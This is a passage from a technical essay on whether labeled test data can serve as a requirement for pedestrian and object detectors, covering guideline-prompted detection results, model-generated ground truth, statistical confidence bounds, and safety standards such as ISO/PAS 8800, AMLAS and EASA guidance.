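Better names helped most with emergency vehicles and children, while images helped most with adults and motorcycles. Scooters and similar devices, which nuScenes calls "personal mobility", needed both. Bicycles gained from the images but hardly at all from the new name, "bicycle bike". The guideline has a rule that the box should include the rider, but step 1 reduces the description to a few search terms, which can't express that rule. The detector could learn it only from the boxes in the example images.

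When the detector also has images, detection of adults drops from 36.9 to 31.8 with the refined names, even though the refined name for "adult" is still "adult". The drop must have another cause, such as the new names of competing classes or chance in training, so a difference of a few points for one class is weak evidence about the wording of that class's name.

Choosing names by their score can also change what a class means. In PandaSet, "pedestrian with object" became "pedestrian with open umbrella", a choice based on a validation set of eight frames. An annotator given the new name would leave out a man carrying a suitcase.

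An earlier benchmark found similar results. In 2024, Madan and colleagues tested several models on nuImages with ten labeled examples per class. MQ-GLIP, a detector that accepts both text and images as prompts, reached an mAP of 17.0 with class names alone, 14.1 with images alone and 21.4 with both. The researchers then had GPT-4o describe the example images and added those descriptions to the prompt. The score for "pushable-pullable", which covers things like carts and wheelbarrows, rose from 3.6 to 15.3, and the score for barriers rose from 11.6 to 15.3, but the score for debris did not improve. The mean over all 18 classes rose by only about 0.6 points, less than these two gains alone would have added, so other classes must have lost a little.

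Neither experiment gave the detector the guideline's full text. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their own text prompts contained only nouns, meaning class names and synonyms. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, come closer to a test of written rules. They collected 100 datasets from a website where anyone can upload labeled images, and deliberately chose subjects that are rare on the web, such as medical scans and industrial defects. For each dataset they prepared instructions of about 500 words, with a description of every class and notes on what to label and what to leave out. They tested two chat models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, and averaged precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

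| Input | Qwen 2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Class names and instructions | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Class names and example images | not tested | 9.8 |
| Class names, instructions and example images | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The instructions raised Qwen's scores in all seven subject areas and lowered Gemini's in all seven. Gemini's score on medical images fell from 5.3 to 0.6. The length of the instructions doesn't fully explain Gemini's lower scores. On a subset of 20 datasets, Gemini scored 11.5 with class names, 5.7 with the full instructions, and 5.4 with a version of about 170 words. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models to detect objects from prompts in a fixed form, so any additional text makes them perform worse.

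The scoring also put the chat models at a disadvantage. Average precision depends on ranking the boxes by confidence, but the models often gave no confidence values, so the researchers set every value to 1. When a separate model supplied the values, Gemini's score with instructions on the 20 datasets rose from 5.7 to 8.3. That recovers less than half of the drop from its class-name score of 11.5, and the comparison still favors the instructions because the class-name score didn't use the separate model's values.

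Labeled examples had a much larger effect when researchers used them for training. GroundingDINO scored 15.7 on the 100 datasets when prompted with class names and 33.7 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. The best detector trained on all the labels reached 59.8. Not all of this gap comes from learning what a class means, because thousands of labels also show how it looks in different light, sizes and positions.

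These results concern models from 2024 and early 2025. Robicheaux and colleagues found that newer Gemini models consistently did better than older ones when given only class names. Such gains don't show that a model has become better at using instructions. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with and without the instructions.

### Reconstructing instructions from labels

Researchers can also run the test in reverse and ask how much of a guideline they could recover from the labels. Chang and colleagues' method in *Thinking Like an Annotator* produces only images with short phrases, but Robicheaux and colleagues needed complete written instructions. They gave GPT-4o the class names, some labeled images, and the nuImages guideline as an example to follow, and asked it to write instructions from which an annotator could recreate the labels in those images.

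GPT-4o often wrote its descriptions from the class names instead of the images. This works for "cardboard" but fails when a name is an abbreviation or has a special meaning in the field, which is when an annotator most needs instructions. People then checked the descriptions and added missing details.

One of the published results, for sorting waste, shows how hard it is to tell a recovered rule from an invented one. Its instructions are to estimate the hidden boundaries of pieces of stone and concrete, but to label only the visible area of hard plastic. The dataset's creators may have followed this rule, or GPT-4o may have invented the distinction. A few examples can't show which is true unless they include partly hidden objects of both kinds.

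The same limit applies to the bicycle rule. Only 22.4% of the cycles in nuImages have a rider, so about 8% of random sets of ten would include no rider. Anyone reconstructing the guideline from such a set would have no evidence of the rule. If all ten cycles had riders, the labels would fit both the actual rule and a rule to ignore cycles without riders.

The people who first labeled these datasets did not work from the instructions that Gemini received. Robicheaux and colleagues then hired 30 contractors to correct the labels, and the contractors chose one convention for each inconsistent dataset and applied it throughout. The instructions may therefore leave out conventions that the labels follow, which could explain some of Gemini's poor results. On the 20 datasets, instructions written by people did no better than the edited GPT-4o drafts. Gemini scored 4.4 with the human-written instructions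 and 5.7 with the drafts, while Qwen scored 6.6 and 7.4.

### Why the models fall short

A model's labels can differ from the annotators' because the guideline lacks a rule, because the model makes poor use of the text, or because it cannot locate objects accurately. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The best evidence for poor localization comes from buses. GroundingDINO had an average precision of 59.8 for buses in the camera image, but its three-dimensional score was 6.4 with the older method of placing boxes. The complete AutoExpert method raised the three-dimensional score to 31.4 without changing the class name "bus". For debris, localization can't be the main problem, because the detector hardly ever found any in the image.

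Gemini's score fell by more than half when instructions were added to the class names. This suggests a fault in how the model handles the text, even if the instructions were incomplete. The instructions took no information away, and an annotator who found them useless could have ignored them.

The effect of missing information is harder to assess. The nuScenes guideline lacks finished three-dimensional boxes for its example images, so Ma and colleagues supplied them and trained a small network on them to correct AutoExpert's output. The network improved the size of the boxes but made their positions slightly worse, and mAP did not rise. This suggests that including a handful of finished boxes in the guideline would not have closed the gap. The text may still have omitted some rules, because annotators at a labeling company also receive training and corrections that never appear in the guideline.

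An experiment to separate these explanations would need three tests on the same few hundred images. First, people who have never worked on the dataset would label the images using exactly the text and pictures that the model receives, without asking questions. Second, the model would receive the annotators' boxes and only have to name the class. Third, the researchers would reverse a rule, for instance by telling the model to leave the rider out of the bicycle box, and see whether its boxes change. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

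| Main cause | New annotators | Model with boxes supplied | Model with a reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline lacks a rule | also disagree with the labels | often names the wrong class | changes its boxes, if the guideline states the rule |
| The model makes poor use of the text | mostly match the labels | often names the wrong class | draws the same boxes as before |
| The model locates objects poorly | mostly match the labels | mostly names the right class | changes its boxes, but draws them inaccurately |

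Reversing a rule also helps when a model may have seen the test data, a possibility that Madan and colleagues say nobody can rule out. The nuScenes guideline and many of its labels are public, so a model might include the rider from memory. It might also leave the rider out because "bicycle" ordinarily means only the vehicle. If its boxes follow both the original and the reversed instruction, neither memory nor ordinary usage can explain the result.

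### When a model writes the ground truth

Speed still gives companies a strong reason to let models label data. AutoExpert takes about 0.64 seconds per lidar scan on four graphics processors, so it could label all 6,019 test frames in just over an hour.

Labels written by a model can be useful for training. Robicheaux and colleagues trained a small detector on 10% of the human labels in each dataset and had it label the remaining images. A second detector trained on both sets of labels scored 41.2, compared with 39.3 for one trained on the human labels alone. These scores show that the method worked because they compare the detectors' output with human labels on separate test images. If a model had written the test labels too, the scores would have measured agreement between two models.

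This can hide most of a detector's failures. Suppose a street recording shows 1,000 pedestrians. The labeling model misses 100 of them and the detector misses 100, but 80 people are in both groups, perhaps because they are sitting down or half hidden. The ground truth then contains 900 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 20:

measured miss rate = 20 / 900 ≈ 2.2%

true miss rate = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

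If the two programs made their mistakes independently, they would miss only about 10 of the same people, and the measured rate would be 90 / 900, or 10%. The labeling model would be just as inaccurate, but its errors would no longer hide the detector's errors.

It is hard to get independent labels by adding another model. Robicheaux and colleagues found that datasets on which Gemini scored badly tended to be difficult for Qwen too, and they suggest this is because the models were trained on similar web data. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Qwen model to choose class names, Qwen produced many of the same terms, and the detector's score fell only from 20.8 to 20.7. Agreement between two such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who labeled separately.

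A company can limit the damage by having people label a random sample of the test images without seeing the model's boxes. If the sample contains 200 pedestrians, the detector in the example would miss about 20 of them, enough to show that a 2.2% miss rate is far too low.

The company also no longer gets questions from annotators. An annotator who sees a kind of scooter that the guideline doesn't mention can flag the image, and the team can then write a rule. In AutoExpert, GPT-4o may answer "unknown" when it can't determine which side of an object faces the camera, but the prompt doesn't allow that answer for an object that may not belong to the class. The program places a box around it anyway, and the team doesn't learn that a rule is missing.

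## Whether labeled data can count as a requirement

Suppose a car maker buys a pedestrian detector from a supplier. The contract needs a condition that both companies can check, but neither can write a formula for "pedestrian". The car maker could attach a set of street images with 3,000 labeled pedestrians, a scoring rule and a pass mark of 99%. When the supplier delivers the detector, an engineer runs it on the images and checks whether its score reaches the pass mark.

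A labeled test set with a pass mark looks like a requirement. The images define the conditions, the labels and pass mark define what the detector must achieve, and a program can check the result in minutes. Some practitioners already think this way. One data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed considers predictive power a functional requirement, one about what the software does. He also said a successful project needs clear requirements, above all a specified evaluation metric.

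### Test data as requirement, training data as design

Kuwajima and colleagues propose using test data as the requirements specification for a neural network and training data as a large part of its design specification. In conventional development, engineers write requirements, produce a design that meets them, and then verify the product. With a neural network, they usually split one set of images into training and test data, so the requirements and the design come from the same source. Under the proposal, the customer and developer agree on the test data at the start, and it should reflect the conditions of actual use. The training data can include far more night scenes than a car would normally encounter if that helps the network do well on the test data.

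Treating training data as design makes sense because changing the data is one of the main ways an engineer changes the product. Vogelsang and Borg quote a comparison of training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a running program. In this comparison, the training data is part of the source code.

The proposal requires more than a pile of labeled images. The customer first specifies how the test data should be distributed. Kuwajima and colleagues give an invented example:

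| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rain | 20% | 10% |

The customer then sets a separate target for each of the four conditions. If 10% of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, a detector that finds none of them but 95% of those in the other three conditions has an overall recall of 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. It would meet a single overall target of 85% but miss the target for rainy nights.

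Many things matter besides weather and time of day. Kuwajima and colleagues mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of difficulties for computer vision programs that had 1,469 entries when they wrote. They suggest that test data could count as complete if it covers all of them. But difficulties also occur together, and 1,469 entries form more than a million pairs. Kuwajima and colleagues call their process a hypothesis, and they regard deriving the test data from higher-level requirements as the main unsolved problem. Engineers still use the same general framework, the V-model, which pairs each stage of requirements and design with a stage of testing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies every phase of it to components built with machine learning.

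### The learned model as the specification

In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) reaches a different conclusion by distinguishing verification from validation. Verification checks whether a program matches its specification, while validation checks whether the specification or the product meets the customer's needs. His example is a function that returns the date after a given date. If the specification names the Gregorian calendar and the function always follows it, the function is correct, even if the customer needed the Hebrew calendar. A wrong answer for even one date would be a bug.

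Kästner argues that engineers have no specification to verify a learned model against. They have a general aim and some examples of inputs and outputs. He accepts that these examples could be seen as partial or implicit specifications, but they provide no rule that determines the correct output for every input. He therefore compares machine learning with requirements engineering instead of programming. A requirements engineer interviews people and generalizes from their answers to a specification, while a training algorithm generalizes from data to a model. On this view, the learned model can be considered the specification. Turning it into running software is routine, and the hard part is validation, which means checking whether the model fits the need.

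The two views treat a miss differently. If the detector overlooks a labeled woman at a crossing, it has departed from the requirements specification, as Kuwajima and colleagues use the term, and engineers check whether its miss rate is still within the permitted limit. For Kästner, the miss is one observation about how well the model fits its purpose. He advises against the term "model bug" because a single wrong prediction isn't usually a reason to reject a model.

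Kästner's view would be difficult to use in the contract. The supplier would deliver the specification together with the product, and the product would satisfy it automatically. The car maker would still have to validate the model, and Kästner concedes that most learned models are too hard to interpret to be validated by reading, as a written specification can be. The car maker would have to run the model on examples and compare its output with what people see in the images, which again requires labels. Labels are therefore the practical standard under both views, and the disagreement is about how binding each label is.

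### What a detector can do and still pass

The contract doesn't exclude a lookup table that stores every test image with its labels, returns those labels when it receives exactly the same image, and returns nothing for any other image. This program would have 100% recall on the test but wouldn't detect anyone on the road.

No supplier would deliberately deliver a program that only memorizes the answers, but a network can memorize them too. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that deep networks easily fit training data even when its labels are random. The usual defense is to keep the test images secret. This prevents memorization, but if the test data is the requirement, the supplier can't read the requirement it has to meet. It would have to work from the guideline, a description of the conditions, the pass mark and perhaps a few sample images, and these would then serve as the requirement.

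A pass mark also allows some failures without specifying which ones. If a detector must find 90% of 100 labeled pedestrians, the ten it misses could be random passers-by or the only ten children. Under the contract, the detector can miss 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians. If wheelchair users are as rare as in nuScenes, about seven of the 3,000 use a wheelchair, and the detector can miss all seven and still pass. No single label is strictly binding under such a rule, because the detector can miss any one of them and pass.

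Engineers can reduce this freedom by setting separate pass marks for "slices", Kästner's term for subsets of the test data such as children or night scenes. They can also limit how misses cluster, as Gauerhof and colleagues do by allowing at most one missed frame in five. Both remedies require someone to decide which failures matter, because the labels don't specify this.

Even a perfect score leaves the detector's behavior partly open. Suppose a toy detector calculates its confidence that a figure is a pedestrian as

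confidence = a × u + b × v,

where u is 1 if the figure has two moving legs and v is 1 if it is on a sidewalk or crossing. Otherwise they are 0. In the training and test images, both values are 1 for every pedestrian and 0 for everything else. Any pair of weights with a + b = 1 then gives a perfect result, because there is one equation for two unknowns. The table shows what two such detectors do with people who were missing from the data:

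| | u | v | Confidence with a = 1, b = 0 | Confidence with a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the test images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheelchair user on a crossing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man walking along a highway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More images of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between these detectors. Only images in which u and v differ would do that.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the same problem in real networks. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that determines the network's starting parameters. They examined systems for images, medical scans, text and patient records, changing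 only choices that left the ordinary test score about the same. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. Some compare subgroups, while others alter the images, for instance by adding noise. The results differed between models, and the researchers found signs of underspecification in every application.

Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that every well-trained model would pick up. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help to predict the labels, so training for a better score encouraged the wrong behavior. In an underspecified case, a good model and a bad one get the same score. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need to test explicitly for any required behavior that the ordinary score doesn't guarantee.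 Somebody must state the behavior before developers can test for it.

### Comparing labels with the qualities of a good requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering, lists qualities that a requirement should have. The table applies five of them to a labeled test set with a pass mark:

| Quality | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | each box has exact coordinates and a class from a fixed list | the same class name can cover different people in two datasets |
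| Complete | every test image has an expected output | no other image has one |
| Consistent | a program can find identical images with different labels | annotators may have labeled similar cases under different rules |
| Verifiable | anyone with the data can recalculate the score | the score measures agreement with the labels, including the wrong ones |
| Traceable | a file can record who drew a box and under which guideline version | nothing connects the box to a hazard |

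Labeled data does best on verifiability. Nobody can check a written requirement such as "the system shall reliably detect pedestrians" as it stands. Incompleteness alone shouldn't disqualify labels, since Kästner points out that comprehensive, formal specifications are rare even for ordinary software, and that engineers routinely work with vague or missing ones. But a written condition applies to cases its author never saw, whereas a box around a truck in one photograph doesn't determine how any other truck should be labeled unless somebody generalizes from it.

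A test set is also incomplete because labels usually record only what is in the image. Echeverría, Derr and colleagues (2026) cite studies showing that developers still mostly test properties of the model and neglect requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as throughput and resource consumption. A detector that takes two seconds per image could score 100% on the labels, even though a car at 50 km/h travels 28 meters in that time.

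For a safety engineer, the most serious weakness of labeled data as a requirement is its lack of traceability. Safety engineers derive each requirement from a hazard, so if they delete one, they can look up which hazard is no longer covered. They have no such way to tell what is lost when they delete one of 3,000 labeled boxes.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how requirements for a network can come from hazards. It presents a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, for a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK. Its developers used a hazard analysis to derive two requirements for the pedestrian recognition component: it must recognize pedestrians satisfactorily, and it must reject input that doesn't resemble the training data, because such input could make the car brake unnecessarily. A formal group review supplied evidence that these requirements follow from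 those for the whole system. The data appears in the argument as context for the requirements. A collection of labeled pedestrians would probably not have led anyone to the second requirement, since it contains no examples of what to reject.

### What 3,000 detected pedestrians prove

Suppose the detector finds all 3,000 labeled pedestrians. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

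(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect result would occur less than one time in twenty. When a test has no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so supporting a miss rate of one in a million would take about 3 million pedestrians.

The cases are rarely independent, because labeled images often come from video. If the 3,000 labels show only 100 people in 30 frames each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, and the bound would then be about 3%. The evidence is even weaker for small groups. Finding all seven wheelchair users only supports an upper bound of about 35% on the miss rate for that group.

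Wrong labels limit what the test can show. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 boxes don't enclose a pedestrian. A perfect detector returns nothing for these boxes, so it appears to miss 1% of pedestrians. The upper bound on its miss rate is then about 1.4%, and the test could never show that it meets a limit of 0.1%. A detector that scores 100% must have reproduced all 30 mistakes, which is a good reason to suspect that its developers trained it on the test data.

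Experts can re-examine the 30 disputed boxes in an afternoon and remove the wrong ones. But reviewing only the apparent misses won't reveal pedestrians nobody labeled. If annotators overlooked 5% of the people in the images, there were about 3,158 pedestrians, and the calculation left out 158 of them. A detector that finds all 3,000 labeled people might find all of the others or none, so its miss rate on these images could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Labeling ten times as many images in the same way would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not narrow this range.

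The calculation also applies only to the conditions in which the images were recorded. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, say the purpose of verification is to provide auditable evidence that a model will continue to satisfy its requirements on inputs outside the training data. A test on 3,000 pedestrians provides such evidence if they are a random sample of the people the car will meet. If the recordings all come from dry summer days, the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to driving in November.

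### Treating the dataset as evidence

Most of these objections disappear if the car maker writes the contract differently:

*In the agreed city area, the detector shall miss at most 1% of pedestrians within 50 meters of the car. Version 2.0 of the annotation guideline determines who is a pedestrian. A testing company shall draw images at random from a year of recorded journeys, and independent annotators shall label them.*

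The requirement now consists of a guideline, a rule for sampling the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), and a threshold. The 3,000 labels are evidence of whether the detector meets the requirement. Similarly, when construction engineers order steel, they specify its strength and how many bars a laboratory must test, but the particular bars tested are not the specification.

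A lookup table fails this requirement because the testing company can sample new images. The supplier can read the whole requirement while the test images stay secret. The testing company can correct a wrong label without changing the requirement. This also answers the argument that errors in labels prevent them from being the specification.

The new wording also separates the threshold from the pass mark. Under the original contract, the detector passed if it missed no more than 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 1.1% would pass that test about a third of the time. For the test to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the detector can miss no more than 20. The companies can negotiate how much confidence they need, and so how many images they will pay for, while the requirement stays at 1%.

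This is a better account of what a labeled test set does, but each part of the new requirement has its own difficulties. The guideline depends on designations, the informal rules by which people recognize things, and it doesn't settle every case. When annotators meet a new kind of vehicle and their supervisor decides that its rider is a pedestrian, later annotators will follow that decision, so the labels add to the requirement. The companies can make this explicit by attaching labeled images of difficult cases to the guideline, just as a customer can order paint by attaching a color sample. These labels should count as part of the requirement because both sides have looked at each one and accepted it. Thousands of test labels that neither side has examined individually don't have the same standing.

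The sampling rule is difficult to write because there is no list of all street scenes to sample from. The scenes in a year of recorded journeys depend on the routes the drivers chose, and Kuwajima and colleagues warn that conditions in operation can drift away from the test data over time. A random sample also contains very few members of small groups. The testing company can add extra wheelchair users to get a useful result for them, but it must then give them less weight in the overall miss rate.

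It is also unclear how to choose the 1%. *RE4AI TechReport*, a report on requirements engineering for AI, introduces the terms "humanly achievable recall" and "humanly achievable precision". A threshold based on what people can achieve would at least be realistic, but how well people find pedestrians in photographs doesn't determine how many misses a braking system can tolerate.

Zave and Jackson require that a specification, together with what engineers know about the surrounding world, guarantee the requirement. Suppose a car can stop in time if its detector finds a pedestrian in at least one of five successive frames. If the detector misses 1% of labeled pedestrians in each frame and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses someone in all five frames is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if it misses the same people in every frame, it will miss one person in a hundred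 in all five. Both detectors meet the 1% threshold, so the threshold can't guarantee safety without a further rule about how misses are distributed over time.

### Partial specifications and what they leave to labels

Engineers can sometimes write rules for part of a concept or part of a detector's behavior. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* discusses a rule under which a figure counts as a pedestrian if it has parts such as legs, a torso, arms and a head. Formal logic can express this rule exactly, but it leaves the parts undefined. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

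They cite a method that partly avoids the problem, the Deformable Part Model, which engineers used successfully for pedestrian detection. It combines learned templates for an object's parts with a model of how the parts fit together. The engineers decide that an object consists of parts, but the method still learns what the parts look like from labeled images. Salay and Czarnecki propose that a specification for a learned component need not be limited to conventional specification languages, which would allow it to include examples.

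Other rules describe how a model's outputs should relate to each other. Kästner gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in medical images and should return the same result if someone crops the image slightly:

for every image x, f(x) = f(crop(x))

A similar rule for a pedestrian detector might be that mirroring a street image should mirror the boxes. Engineers can test such rules on any number of unlabeled images, because they only need to compare two outputs. However, a detector that never returns a box would satisfy both the mirror rule and the rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall. Engineers can use such rules to reject some bad detectors, but they still need labels to show that a detector finds the people in an image.

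Barzamini and colleagues use partial specifications to choose training images. They collected words that often appear near "pedestrian" in books, and used programs to recognize objects and the relations between them in about 52,000 images from five datasets. This produced a list of short statements, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian carrying umbrella". The researchers could then look for statements that a dataset doesn't illustrate. EuroCity Persons had 231 statements that appeared in none of the other four datasets, while CityPersons had 9.

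Barzamini and colleagues then added 2,797 images from the other datasets to CityPersons to illustrate statements it lacked, which nearly doubled the training set. A detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 42 to 54 on one set of images and from 57 to 71 on another. Part of the gain may come from having more images, although they report that their selection did better than adding images at random. The test also favored the expanded dataset, because 395 of the 841 test images came from the newly added material.

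The list needs human review. It includes "pedestrian has-a motorist", where the program chose "has-a" only because it identified "motorist" as a noun. It also includes pedestrians riding horses and motorcycles, because the researchers counted anyone the object detector labeled as a person, man or woman as a potential pedestrian. Those statements would conflict with a guideline that puts riders in their own class. Even a corrected list would only help engineers decide which images to collect. Annotators would still have to find and box the pedestrians in them, and the program that generated many of the statements was itself trained on labeled images.

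A list of things that accompany pedestrians doesn't show which of them a network might mistake for the pedestrian. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) address this by drawing a diagram of causes before anyone collects data. Their example is a Siemens system that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade makes the motor vibrate and can also cause a cooling fault, so a network might learn to treat vibration as the sign of one. The team therefore required the training data to include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault, and ruled out classifying cooling faults from vibration alone.

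The same reasoning would distinguish the two versions of the toy detector. An engineer who knows that people usually appear on sidewalks, but that the sidewalk doesn't make them pedestrians, would ask for images of people elsewhere and of sidewalks without people. Each request could be traced to a stated piece of knowledge, which isn't possible with labels alone. So far the evidence for this method is a demonstration from three workshops with two engineers and two researchers, who did not report training a network on the resulting data. The method also assumes that someone can label each case correctly. An engineer can inspect a motor to see whether its cooling has failed, but an annotator usually decides whether an image shows a pedestrian.

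Rules can also specify how accurate perception must be for the rest of the car to work safely. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would keep the car safe if perception were perfect. It then corrects the values the controller receives, using a "perception contract" that bounds the error of the real perception software. Suppose the contract allows distance estimates in fog to be up to 20% too high or too low. If the software reports a vehicle 24 meters ahead, the true distance is between 20 and 30 meters, and a cautious correction would give the controller 20 meters.

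Such a bound has a unit and a clear connection to safety, so it is much closer to an ordinary engineering requirement than a collection of boxes is. Engineers still need reference measurements to determine how large the errors are in fog. The bound also applies only when there is a vehicle ahead and the detector finds it, because a missed vehicle has no distance estimate to correct. Testing for such misses again requires someone to label the vehicles that are there.

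## What safety standards and the EU AI Act ask of labels

Safety standards and laws treat labeled data as a requirement, as something that must meet requirements, or as evidence that a detector is safe. The texts that matter most for perception mainly set requirements for the data and use test results as evidence. Only AMLAS, a method from the University of York, also describes data as a form of specification.

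### Road vehicles and data quality

Until recently, car makers had no safety standard for learned components. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a dissertation submitted in 2022, Gauerhof (2024) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explained how to make such components safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when no part has failed. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

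Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, and then derive requirements for the datasets. They verify the datasets against these requirements and analyze how faults in the data could make the component unsafe. A misplaced bounding box therefore counts as a failure to meet a data requirement, but developers still have to decide who counts as a pedestrian. Test results serve as evidence in a structured argument that the component is safe.

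The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. ISO and IEC published the first four parts in 2024 and a fifth, on governance, in 2025. Part 2 offers ways to measure data quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 includes guidance on organizing the labeling of training data. Under the series, labels must meet requirements, but each organization sets its own targets. One company could aim for 95% correct labels and another for 99.9%, and both could follow the series. According to *RE for AI in Practice*, car makers and suppliers often use the series alongside their own in-house rules.

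### From a pedestrian crossing to a box

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes a six-stage process that produces a safety case while engineers develop a machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full account. Engineers identify the safety requirements that apply to the component, translate them into requirements for the model, and derive data requirements from those. The remaining stages cover training, verification and installation in the vehicle.

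Paterson and colleagues describe data as "an encoding of component specifications", because representative datasets replace the detailed specification that programmers would normally work from. Engineers using AMLAS must also write requirements for the data, check the data against them, and include the results in the safety case.

The crossing example by Gauerhof and colleagues shows how the chain of requirements works. They used an earlier, five-stage version of the York process, but its early steps closely match those of AMLAS:

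| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Detector performance | from 50 meters away, identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, miss none in more than one of five frames, and place them within 50 centimeters of their true position |
| Detector robustness | perform as required throughout the operating domain (here, UK roads in daylight and varying weather) and despite defined faults in other components |
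| Data | include crossings and pedestrians of the kinds found in the UK, a sufficient range of distances, and partly hidden pedestrians |
| Labels | label every pedestrian correctly, with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

The robustness requirement determines much of the data. Because cameras wear out, for example, the images must include the effects of a scratched lens.

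The rule for boxes follows from the performance requirement. If a label left out a pedestrian's arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50-centimeter limit when it had actually exceeded it. Requiring the box to contain the whole person prevents this, but annotators could satisfy that rule with enormous boxes, and the car would then treat free road as occupied. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore add an upper limit. If the smallest box that contains the person has width *w* and height *h*, the label must satisfy

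*w* ≤ box width ≤ 1.1 × *w* and *h* ≤ box height ≤ 1.1 × *h*.

They do not derive the 10% from the 50 centimeters, and a calculation suggests that the two figures are poorly matched. With a level camera 1.5 meters above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person half a meter wide and 1.8 meters tall appears 10 pixels wide and 36 pixels tall at 50 meters. If an annotator draws both sides of the box one pixel too far out, the box is 12 pixels wide, which breaks the 10% rule. But a pixel at that distance covers only 5 centimeters on the road, so the error is harmless.

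The rule is too lenient about the lower edge. The person's feet are 30 pixels below the horizon. If the box extends 3 pixels too far down, it is 39 pixels tall, still within the limit of 39.6. Software that calculates distance from the lower edge would then place the person 1,000 × 1.5 / 33 ≈ 45 meters away instead of 50, an error nine times the permitted 50 centimeters. The car has a stereo camera, which can measure distance by comparing two images, so it may not depend on that edge. For a car with a single camera, the labeling rule would need a separate, much tighter limit for the feet.

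The rule also leaves open whether "the whole person" includes legs hidden behind a parked car. Paterson and colleagues settle this in their own example, a stop-sign detector, by requiring the box to contain the entire sign even if part of it is hidden. But they set no upper limit on the box's size, so a box twice as wide as the sign would comply.

### Checking a dataset against its requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues compared their data requirements with JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe. It contains no British pelican crossings, no fog, and nobody with a visible disability or an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians are much closer than 50 meters. They also found little information on how JAAD's creators had drawn the boxes around pedestrians, and none on how anyone had checked them. Under this method, a dataset can fail to meet the requirements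 even if every box is correct, because a safety case needs evidence of that.

The researchers also trained a detector on JAAD. Its miss rate, averaged over several false-alarm rates, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. With the camera assumed above, an adult 50 meters away, where the car has to decide to stop, would be only 36 pixels tall. Neither figure includes pedestrians that small, so neither would show whether the detector works at that distance.

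In AMLAS, the data for the final check also differs from the random sample in the contract between car maker and supplier. Developers train a model on one dataset and choose between versions of it with another. Verification uses a third dataset, which is kept unused until the developers consider the model ready for release. Paterson and colleagues want that dataset to contain an unusually large share of difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate doesn't estimate how often the detector will miss something on the road.

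### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper on machine learning for companies seeking approval of aircraft and other aviation systems. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA says companies should write quality requirements for their data and verify their datasets against them, for example by checking that no test image also appears in the training set. Companies should also be able to trace every dataset to its source and reproduce each processing step.

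Issue 02 treats test data as evidence and separates two checks. First, a company should measure the model's performance on the test set. Second, it should verify the model's behavior against its requirements and confirm that the test cases cover all of them. Suppose a requirement for a pedestrian detector mentioned wheelchair users but the test set contained none. The detector could score 100% on the first check, but the second would reveal the gap. If a poor test result leads the company to correct or add data, it may also need a new, independent test set.

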